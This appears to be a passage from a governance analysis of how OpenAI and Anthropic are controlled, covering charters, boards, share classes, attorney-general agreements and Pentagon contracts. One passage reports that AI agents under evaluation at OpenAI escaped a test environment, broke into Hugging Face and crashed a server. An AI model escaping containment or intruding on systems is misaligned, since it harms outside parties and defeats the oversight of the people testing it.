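Supporters of shareholder control base their case on ownership. The appeals court in the Dow case saw no reason why managers should stop shareholders from asking one another whether to use their assets in a way that was "more socially responsible but possibly less profitable". Justice Douglas said that large companies hold immense and almost unchecked power. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include public and union pension funds, makes the more modest case that proposals are an inexpensive way for owners to express a collective view and have improved corporate governance over 50 years.

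Opponents reply that a shareholder meeting is a poor place to run a business. The SEC told Congress in the 1950s that in most cases it was "manifestly impracticable" for shareholders to decide management problems at such meetings. The objection is stronger for military sales, because contract details may be classified and shareholders cannot evaluate terms they are not allowed to read. It applies more to votes on individual contracts than to votes on a general rule about what the company makes, since shareholders can decide whether they want to own a weapons supplier without seeing a contract.

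The other main objection is the burden on companies. According to ESG Dive, Atkins complains that social and environmental proposals take up managers' time, often have little to do with the company's business and have politicised annual meetings. He has noted that one person was behind about 41% of the proposals that went to a vote in the 2025–26 season, and that only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority. He calls this the "tyranny of the minority". The burden is real, but the phrase is an exaggeration, because a minority that loses an advisory vote has not forced the company to adopt its proposal.

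A more serious difficulty for opponents of military AI is that shareholders may disagree with them. Dow's shareholders rejected the napalm proposal by more than thirty to one, and Amazon's rejected the limit on facial recognition by a similar margin. If shareholders could give binding orders about products, this power would restrain the company only while a majority wanted it to, and a majority could also order a reluctant board to take a Pentagon contract.

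Employees often feel more strongly than outside shareholders about military and surveillance sales, and many of them own shares. But Alphabet grants its staff Class C shares, which carry no votes.

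## OpenAI: a published charter, a nonprofit board and two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), it told California's charity regulator that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 the nonprofit created a business to raise money. Investors and employees acquired stakes in the business but had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board, which controlled both organisations.

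### The Charter, the certificate and the usage policy

OpenAI's best-known commitments are in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles it published in 2018. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to spread the benefits of AGI widely. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The passage most relevant to military work is a promise to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. The Charter does not mention weapons or surveillance.

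The Charter is a page on OpenAI's website, and company law does not stop the leadership from rewriting it.

OpenAI's actual corporate charter is the certificate of incorporation it filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. The nonprofit's original purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit and not for anyone's private gain. The certificate also "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to that purpose. OpenAI later reworded the purpose, which is now to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", as quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure. An attorney general can go to court over a breach of the certificate, but the purpose is so broad that a board could cite it to justify either accepting or refusing a weapons contract.

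The usage policy sets out what customers may do with OpenAI's products, and management can change it at any time. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted the policy's ban on "military and warfare" uses. Customers still could not use the products to develop weapons or injure people, but armed forces could now use them for other work. OpenAI did not have to amend its certificate or ask a regulator, and it did not change the Charter. In December 2024 the company announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, to help defend American forces against drones.

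OpenAI also describes its mission in its annual tax filings. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from this description when it restructured. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's conduct, treats this as removing safety from the nonprofit's mission. The new wording may reflect the leaders' priorities, but a tax filing cannot amend a certificate of incorporation.

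### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Under the bylaws OpenAI filed in 2017, the directors were the nonprofit's only members, so they elected and removed one another. The board could remove the chief executive with or without cause. A majority of the members could act by signing a written consent, without holding a meeting or notifying the others.

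Three of the board's six directors were co-founders of OpenAI: Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent. AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI’s Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power* explains that Sutskever and the independent directors made up the majority they needed. If the 2017 bylaws were still in force, these four could lawfully remove Altman as chief executive and remove both him and Brockman as directors.

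The board removed Altman on Friday 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no details. Brockman did not know about the meeting beforehand, according to Fortune (2023). His fellow directors removed him from the board, and he then resigned from the company. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board and no vote.

Over the weekend the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, tried to bring Altman and Brockman back. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video company Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs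 for everyone.

Late on Tuesday, the fifth day, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. According to *Non-profit motives*, D'Angelo was the only member of the old board who stayed, and new directors joined him, with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair.

No court had overruled the board, and the letter had no legal force. The directors could have refused to resign and kept control of the nonprofit, but the organisation would have had hardly any staff. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave credible because they could move together, within days, to a company that could afford the computing power they needed.

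In most disputes over military work, employees are trying to restrain their leaders. At OpenAI, employees acting together used the same bargaining power that might stop a weapons contract to return the chief executive to his post, against the wishes of the board whose job was to guard the mission. They may have believed that they were protecting the mission themselves, from directors who were about to destroy the company without explaining why. They also had money at stake, since many held a share in the business.

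The directors' silence weakened their position. A board that enforces a mission by firing executives needs to persuade the staff that it has a good reason, which is hard to do once they have begun to leave.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against other interests, would run it. The nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science.

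OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities, so OpenAI's plan could go ahead only if neither objected. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024, when the plan was known only from news reports.

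Former employees and charities petitioned both officials to block the plan. In a letter that May, OpenAI (2025) assured California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it was meeting all its legal obligations. The same month, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Bonta and Jennings negotiated the terms over the following months, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

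The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is called OpenAI Group PBC. At the closing, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The stake has since made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

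The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, and not from its 26% stake. Class N gives it the sole power to appoint the Group's directors, and the power to remove them. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its other shares and still control the board. The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or create other shares that vote on directors.

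Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only with two-thirds of all shareholder votes, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months (Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025)). If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the others need about 90% of the remaining shares. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, they would need only about 78%. OpenAI has filed initial paperwork to go public, which would probably dilute the stake.

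The attorneys general also secured an unusual clause in the Group's certificate. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The clause relies on the exception for charters in section 141(a). It shows that OpenAI's investors were willing to own a company whose charter bars directors from considering profit in some decisions.

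The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the whole company develops and deploys its models. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or to halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires a contract between the Foundation and the Group to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of the Group's board but cannot be one of its directors.

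The weak point is the phrase "safety and security", which Bracy notes the Group's certificate does not define. The nonprofit's board described the committee's authority in a September 2024 written consent that OpenAI has not published. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the special rules cover only technical dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a bioweapon, or also a customer's plan to use a working model in a war.

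Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the business directly and had a right to all profits above a cap. OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. The restructuring removed all of this. The Foundation received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The campaigners fear this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution, because the people who can halt a release would also see their charity gain if the company grew quickly.

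OpenAI also made it harder to repeat the events of 2023. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, dismissing the chief executive takes the votes of two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which relies on an expert witness's analysis in a lawsuit against OpenAI. By autumn 2026 the Group had eight such directors, so a dismissal needed six votes and any three directors could block it.

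The Foundation could get around this by replacing the Group's directors. If it decides by simple majority, six of its eleven directors would have to vote for that. Two of the eleven sit only on the Foundation's board, so with their support, only four of the directors who serve on both boards would have to agree. This would be drastic, and directors who remember 2023 would expect the staff to resist.

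### Who can enforce the promises

The memorandum is an agreement between California's attorney general and the nonprofit. It has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. The Superior Court in San Francisco settles any disputes. Delaware's conditions are similar, and Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

| Promise | Who can enforce it | How long it lasts |
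|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can remove them | The Foundation; the attorneys general | While the Foundation holds Class N stock |
| The Group's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The Foundation, by removing directors; the attorneys general | Until the Foundation approves a change to the certificate and both attorneys general let it pass |
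| The safety committee can halt a release | The Foundation, under its contract with the Group; the attorneys general | No end date; California must have notice of material changes |
| At least two Foundation directors stay off the Group's board | The attorneys general | No end date |
| The Group publishes the OpenAI Charter | The attorneys general | No end date, but the wording can change |
| Customers keep to the usage policy | OpenAI | Until management changes the policy |

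The middle column does not list employees, users or members of the public. The memorandum applies only to its two parties, so a researcher who believed OpenAI had broken it could write to Bonta but could not sue under it.

The Foundation can also choose to end its control, because the memorandum lets its board decide whether to give up the Class N stock. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the Group or a cut in its Class N rights. The attorney general can use that time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court, but has no veto and would have to persuade a judge to block the decision.

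The OpenAI Charter gained little legal force from the restructuring. According to Delaware's summary of the commitments, the Group will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, which a lawyer in Jennings's office called a key concession. California's memorandum, however, only obliges the Group to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise to stop competing and help a rival would legally bind the Group only if it were in the Group's certificate, which it is not. An attorney general might still argue that a board that ignored the Charter had broken its agreement, but OpenAI could reply that it had published the Charter as promised.

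Enforcement therefore depends on two elected attorneys general who have many other duties. Lawfare considers leaving such important decisions to them a key flaw. Their interests also differ from humanity's. For example, the first commitment in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble includes praise for the jobs and revenue the company brings. But an attorney general has investigators, can sue and holds no shares in the company. In most other disputes of this kind, members and employees have had less support than that.

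### The first year

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's conduct against 20 commitments. The campaigners found it compliant with 5 and presumed, without direct evidence, that it was meeting 8 more. They judged 3 potentially broken, 1 partly met, and the remaining 3 uncertain or not yet due. The large share of presumptions is a serious finding because it means that outsiders cannot check most of the agreement. OpenAI had not yet published its first required annual report on progress towards the mission.

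The Foundation and the Group still have almost the same directors. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to advance the mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". Critics reply that a board can hardly supervise itself. Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties, but training cannot remove the conflict when a decision is good for investors and bad for the mission.

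OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 it added two executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain noted that both run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded a nonprofit research group. He also joined the safety committee and may observe the Group's board but not vote on it.

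Christiano knows the subject, and the OpenAI Foundation says he has been "an independent voice" on the industry's safeguards. He still advises the federal government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that his appointment met the requirement, but suggests that it was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. It also points out that 9 of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

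The appointment fits Delaware's condition, which requires two directors outside the Group's board. California's text differs slightly, requiring "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this means one of the October 2025 directors should have left the Group's board, but OpenAI recruited someone new and left the existing overlap intact. Bonta's office could reasonably accept this, since it achieves the same minimum number of nonprofit-only directors.

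There is some evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. But its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them supervise the Group. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Group "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", a much smaller role than the memorandum gives it.

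The hardest test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

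Not For Private Gain cites this and other incidents as evidence that the rule that directors consider only the mission may have been broken. The evidence is suggestive at best, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether directors made any of these decisions or what they considered. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but it hasn't said whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. The power to halt a release would not have helped, because the models were still in testing. The committee would have needed to hear about the problem in June and order the tests to stop.

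On 16 November Bonta sued the Foundation and the Group. He alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" and blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

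The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page. Bonta could use these laws against any business, with or without a charitable mission, and he wouldn't have to prove what a director was thinking. His suit shows that an attorney general will take OpenAI to court, but it may not settle what the memorandum requires.

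### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early director of OpenAI, sued the company and its leaders in *Musk v. Altman*, accusing them of abandoning the charitable mission for profit. In May 2026 the jury found that he had missed the legal deadline for bringing his claims. The claims therefore failed, and the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had breached its mission.

OpenAI won the case, but without a ruling that its conduct was proper. The time limit on suing makes it particularly hard to enforce a mission. An organisation usually drifts from its purpose in small steps, so a founder may have little to complain about at the first step and may be too late to sue by the time the change is obvious.

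The trial did reveal evidence that outsiders could not otherwise have obtained, including the testimony of Kolter and Taylor and the new rule on dismissing the chief executive. It also exposed some directors' business interests. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. During the trial, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit his agreement in light of the evidence (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)).

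### The Pentagon agreement

Four months after adopting its new structure, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman announced the agreement on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic ran out. The Pentagon could use the models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said the terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. After criticism, the two sides revised the wording on surveillance within days.

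OpenAI has not made clear who approved the agreement. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to reveal whether the safety committee had reviewed the agreement or had any say in it. The rules did not plainly require a review. A sale to a government is not among the actions that require the Foundation's written approval or 21 days' notice to California.

Two provisions of the Group's certificate could have mattered. The mission is too general to decide the question, because directors could disagree about whether arming a democracy benefits humanity. The clause on safety and security has more force. If putting a model on a classified network counts as a safety or security issue, the directors had to ignore the revenue and the risk of losing the Pentagon's goodwill, and the committee could have insisted on safeguards or refused. If it counts as an ordinary sale, the directors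 could consider the money like any other board. OpenAI has not said which reading it follows.

The Charter's promise about uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power fits the subject better than anything in the certificate. Someone who opposed the agreement could quote it against OpenAI, especially on surveillance. But the promise is not in the certificate, and a court would probably hesitate to stop a contract because of it.

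The Foundation's directors could have blocked the agreement without any of these provisions. All but one of them also sat on the Group's board, and they could have told that board to refuse the agreement and replaced any director who disagreed.

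## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors and shares that let employees vote

Anthropic's charter divides the power to elect directors among a trust, the founders and the other shareholders, whereas a single nonprofit appoints every director of OpenAI's business. The charter also gives employees their own class of voting shares. The founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic the following year. In 2023 they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to choose some of its directors. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that year that the trust elected one of five directors and would eventually elect three.

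Anthropic rewrote its corporate charter to go public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. By then the filing had gone through seven drafts. The first had no special share for the founders, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of the drafts. A later draft added a share that carries 50.1% of the general vote.

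### The five classes of shares

The public can buy only Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Three of the other four classes carry votes but no right to profits.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
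| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders; one share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The LTBT; one share | Elects and removes certain directors; generally no other votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | None |

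Anthropic's Class N stock is unrelated to the OpenAI stock of the same name. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that after the flotation Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, all without a general vote. Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares, and so regain their votes, when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann is not a member. He has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the prospectus describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder".

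The number of votes carried by the founders' Class F share adjusts so that it always equals 50.1% of the total. If 9 billion Class A shares can vote, the Class F share counts for about 9.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then issues another billion Class A shares, it counts for about 10.04 billion. Selling ordinary stock therefore cannot shrink the founders' majority, whereas at Alphabet each sale slightly shrinks Page and Brin's.

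Based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders together also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some stock options. With 9 billion Class A shares outstanding, that would bring their share of the general vote to almost 60% if all seven voted the same way.

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to cast the Class F share, so four people can settle an ordinary shareholder vote. Some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A holders' votes, according to Libnanews, which summarises the final prospectus.

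That rule could matter after one founder leaves. Suppose the remaining six split three to three over a shareholder proposal for a report on military sales. If 70% of the Class A votes support it, the Class F share's votes also split 70 to 30, and the proposal passes. The other shareholders therefore decide the outcome when the founders are tied, although such a proposal would only advise the board.

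A founder can keep a vote in Founder LLC while owning very little of the company. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each founder may sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the flotation before losing that vote. The remaining 2% would be just under 5 million shares, worth about $400 million at the offer price. The founders could therefore fulfil their non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares and still keep their votes.

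### The seven seats on the board

Shareholders elect three of Anthropic's seven directors in the general vote, so any four founders can fill those seats even if every other shareholder objects. The trustees use the Class T share to elect another three and can remove those directors on their own.

The trust also holds the seventh seat, but the trustees cannot appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Nasdaq ordinarily requires independent directors on that committee. But because the trust can elect a majority of the board, Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on the committee (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

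The trust elects a majority of the board only with the committee's agreement, a condition that news reports usually leave out. If the trustees come to believe that management is taking reckless risks, they can replace three directors at once, but they cannot remove the seventh director on their own. If the seventh and the founders' three directors all side with management, the new directors lose every vote by four to three.

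The founders cannot choose the seventh director without the trustees either. If that director resigned and the two sides could not agree on a successor, the board would have six members and might split evenly. A tied motion fails, so a deadlock would usually help whoever was already running the company.

The trust also cannot dismiss an executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", and NDTV Profit confirms that the new charter does not change this. The board can dismiss Dario Amodei, but that takes a majority of four of the seven directors, and the trustees can be sure of choosing only three.

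The trustees are hard to hold to account. The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. Zinner explains that the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee. Terms last a year and can be renewed without limit. No shareholder or employee elects the trustees, so if they neglected the mission, only the people who can overrule them could correct it.

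### What employees can do with Class E

Class E shares give employees a role in overruling the trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and read the October filing closely, concludes that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. On this reading, the founders need employees' support because their 50.1% is not enough by itself.

Employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, Mowshowitz writes, and an engineer who has pledged nothing may have little or no say. The rule gives the most weight to people who have given up some of their gains from a higher share price. It also favours early employees, who had the most valuable stock to pledge.

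Giving employees one vote per pledged share can produce a very different result from giving each employee one vote. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Suppose 300 early employees have each pledged 1 million shares and the other 5,000 have each pledged 10,000. The early group would have 300 million votes and everyone else would have 50 million. Suppose also, for illustration, that overruling the trustees requires the founders' consent and two-thirds of the employee votes, or about 233.3 million.

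Four founders and 234 early employees could then overrule the trust, even if the other 5,066 employees, 96% of the staff, voted against. A group of 117 early employees could also stop the founders by refusing, because the remaining votes would fall just short of two-thirds. The vote would also fail if all 5,300 employees wanted to overrule the trustees but four founders did not.

Employees cannot use Class E to propose an amendment to the corporate charter. Under Delaware law the board must propose every amendment, and Anthropic's trustees choose most of the board. The trust, which holds Class T, could also veto an ordinary amendment that harmed the special rights of its share, because it would get a separate vote. A power to overrule the trustees therefore has to be in the charter or the trust's own rules from the start.

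Under the board authority rule, the directors and the managers they appoint still decide on sales to an army. Class E does not let the staff collectively approve or reject a contract. Employees who own Class A shares can support a shareholder proposal on military work, but four founders can defeat it.

Anthropic has nevertheless shown that a large American company can put employee votes in its charter and still sell its shares. It did so for a narrow purpose, but another charter could give the same kind of share a vote on a specified use of AI. Its drafters would have to decide whether to base votes on pledged stock, as Anthropic does, or give each employee one vote.

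In 2023, OpenAI's staff had no vote, but after the board dismissed a popular chief executive, they forced out most of its members by threatening to leave. Anthropic's charter, by contrast, gives founders and employees a lawful way to prevail over the trustees who guard the mission. This could avoid a destructive walkout, but it could also let the founders use the loyalty of employees, whose pay and promotion they control, to defeat the trustees who are supposed to watch them.

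### When few founders remain

The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. Under the final prospectus, as Libnanews describes it, a transition begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. The company takes back the share 450 days later, without paying for it. The two periods add up to about a year and a half. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) analysed the October version and put the delay at about three years. Dissolving Founder LLC could also end the arrangement.

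It therefore takes at least three founders to hold the majority indefinitely. If the other four left, any two of the remaining three who agreed could cast 50.1% of the general vote.

Class E expires with Class F, so employees then lose their special votes. Class A holders decide general matters from that point and elect the directors not chosen by the trust. If the Class T share is still in place, the trustees keep their seats on the board, and the founders and employees can no longer overrule them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he expects this to happen well after the most important decisions about advanced AI.

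Investors would not gain quick control even then. KSL reports that the board would divide into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election in any one year, and the trust would fill some of those. Shareholders would also normally need cause to remove a director early. This design would slow both a hostile takeover and a campaign by investors to make the company stop a particular kind of work.

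The charter also allows for the trust to end. Anthropic says it wants "to preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Whatever happens to the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

### Can shareholders still amend the trust away?

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. The company presented this override as a safeguard in case an untested arrangement went wrong.

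Critics thought it could make the trust powerless. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, obtained successive versions of the charter from the state of Delaware and examined the voting thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. He considered them the only new information that was moderately important and kept his earlier concerns. Fortune (2026) later called the power a "kill switch" in a report on a paper that still judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

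The clearest danger was that Amazon, Google and a few other large investors, if they held enough votes between them, might remove the trust when it limited profits. An activist investor might also buy enough shares to reach the threshold, replace the management with people who would put profit first, and sell once the share price had risen. Investors would have a stronger incentive to remove the trust the more it cost them.

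The new charter largely removes that danger. Amazon and Google hold shares without a general vote, the public's shares can never carry more votes than Class F, and on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees can now overrule the trustees. An outside investor could not gain that power by buying stock on the market.

But the founders are also the people whose decisions the trust most needs to check. Dario Amodei runs the company, Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs the board, and the other founders are close colleagues. The trust was once at the mercy of investors who might want more profit, and is now exposed to managers who might want more freedom. This could make a ban on weapons work more or less secure, depending on whether the pressure to drop it came from the stock market or from the executives.

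### Anthropic's reasons, and the sceptics

Anthropic justifies the founders' power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times. It expects the structure to hinder unwanted mergers, takeover bids and attempts to remove directors, and acknowledges that it has no direct precedent among listed companies (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*). The trustees cannot gain from the share price, so Anthropic expects them to judge more independently whether the company is balancing profit against its mission.

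There is a sound case for this arrangement. Building safe AI may mean delaying a profitable product, and investors who can replace the board may not allow that. Anthropic tells buyers of its stock that its purpose may cost them money. Dividing power between the trustees and the founders also gives some protection against a mistake by either, since the trustees cannot suddenly take control and the founders cannot quietly fill every board seat.

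Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised OpenAI and spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that Anthropic wanted stability, but she thought a crisis like OpenAI's could still happen there.

The law professor Stavros Gadinis doubts that the trust can control much. He told La Nación that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions for directors or managers. In a disagreement, they can only replace directors, and he thinks they might lack the power to replace most of the board. He expects the disclosures required of a listed company to be as powerful an incentive as the special shares. This may be optimistic for military work, since a company can publish its revenue in detail and still be forbidden to describe a classified contract.

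Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also worries that people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and may not ask the right questions about it. That worry is a stronger objection to founder control than a suspicion of greed, because a founder who had given away 98% of his stock could still be wrong, and the charter would still let him vote.

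Another concern is whether the trustees know enough about AI. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Trustees do not need to know how to train models to recognise a dishonest executive, but they would need good advice to question an executive's assurance that a targeting system was reliable.

No one yet knows what would happen if the trustees and the founders clashed openly, which the Los Angeles Times calls one of the murkier parts of the arrangement. The charter gives each side some seats and some vetoes, but the seventh director's loyalties and the employees' mood might decide the outcome. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that people who use Anthropic's models have no say in who sets the limits on the models' use, even if they buy the company's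 shares or pay for a subscription.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's best-known limit on military work predates the new charter by nine months. In 2025 the company won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models ran on classified networks, where officials used them for tasks such as intelligence analysis and planning. But Anthropic did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

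In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "all lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Such terms let the government use a model for any purpose the law permits and would have removed both red lines. The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the evening of Friday 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon might cancel the contract and declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It also threatened to make the company provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, the law that Dow's critics had to allow for in 1969. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the Pentagon was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

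He refused in a public statement on 26 February. On surveillance, he argued that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of a person's life, and that the law had not caught up. On weapons, he argued mainly that current models were not reliable enough to attack targets without human control. But he wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

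About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. The government had used such measures mainly against foreign suppliers it suspected of spying or sabotage. Hegseth relied on two supply-chain laws, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. A designation can cost a company far more than its own government contract, because other military suppliers may also have to stop using its products.

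### The litigation

On 9 March, Anthropic sued in federal court in San Francisco, arguing that the government was punishing it for its public position on AI safety, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It also filed a separate challenge in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because disputes under one of the two laws go directly to that court.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech and that the government had acted against it for that reason. The court did not have to decide whether Anthropic's red lines were wise. The Pentagon could answer that it needed a supplier it could rely on in wartime, but it could have addressed that concern by no longer buying Claude, without also warning every other contractor away from the company.

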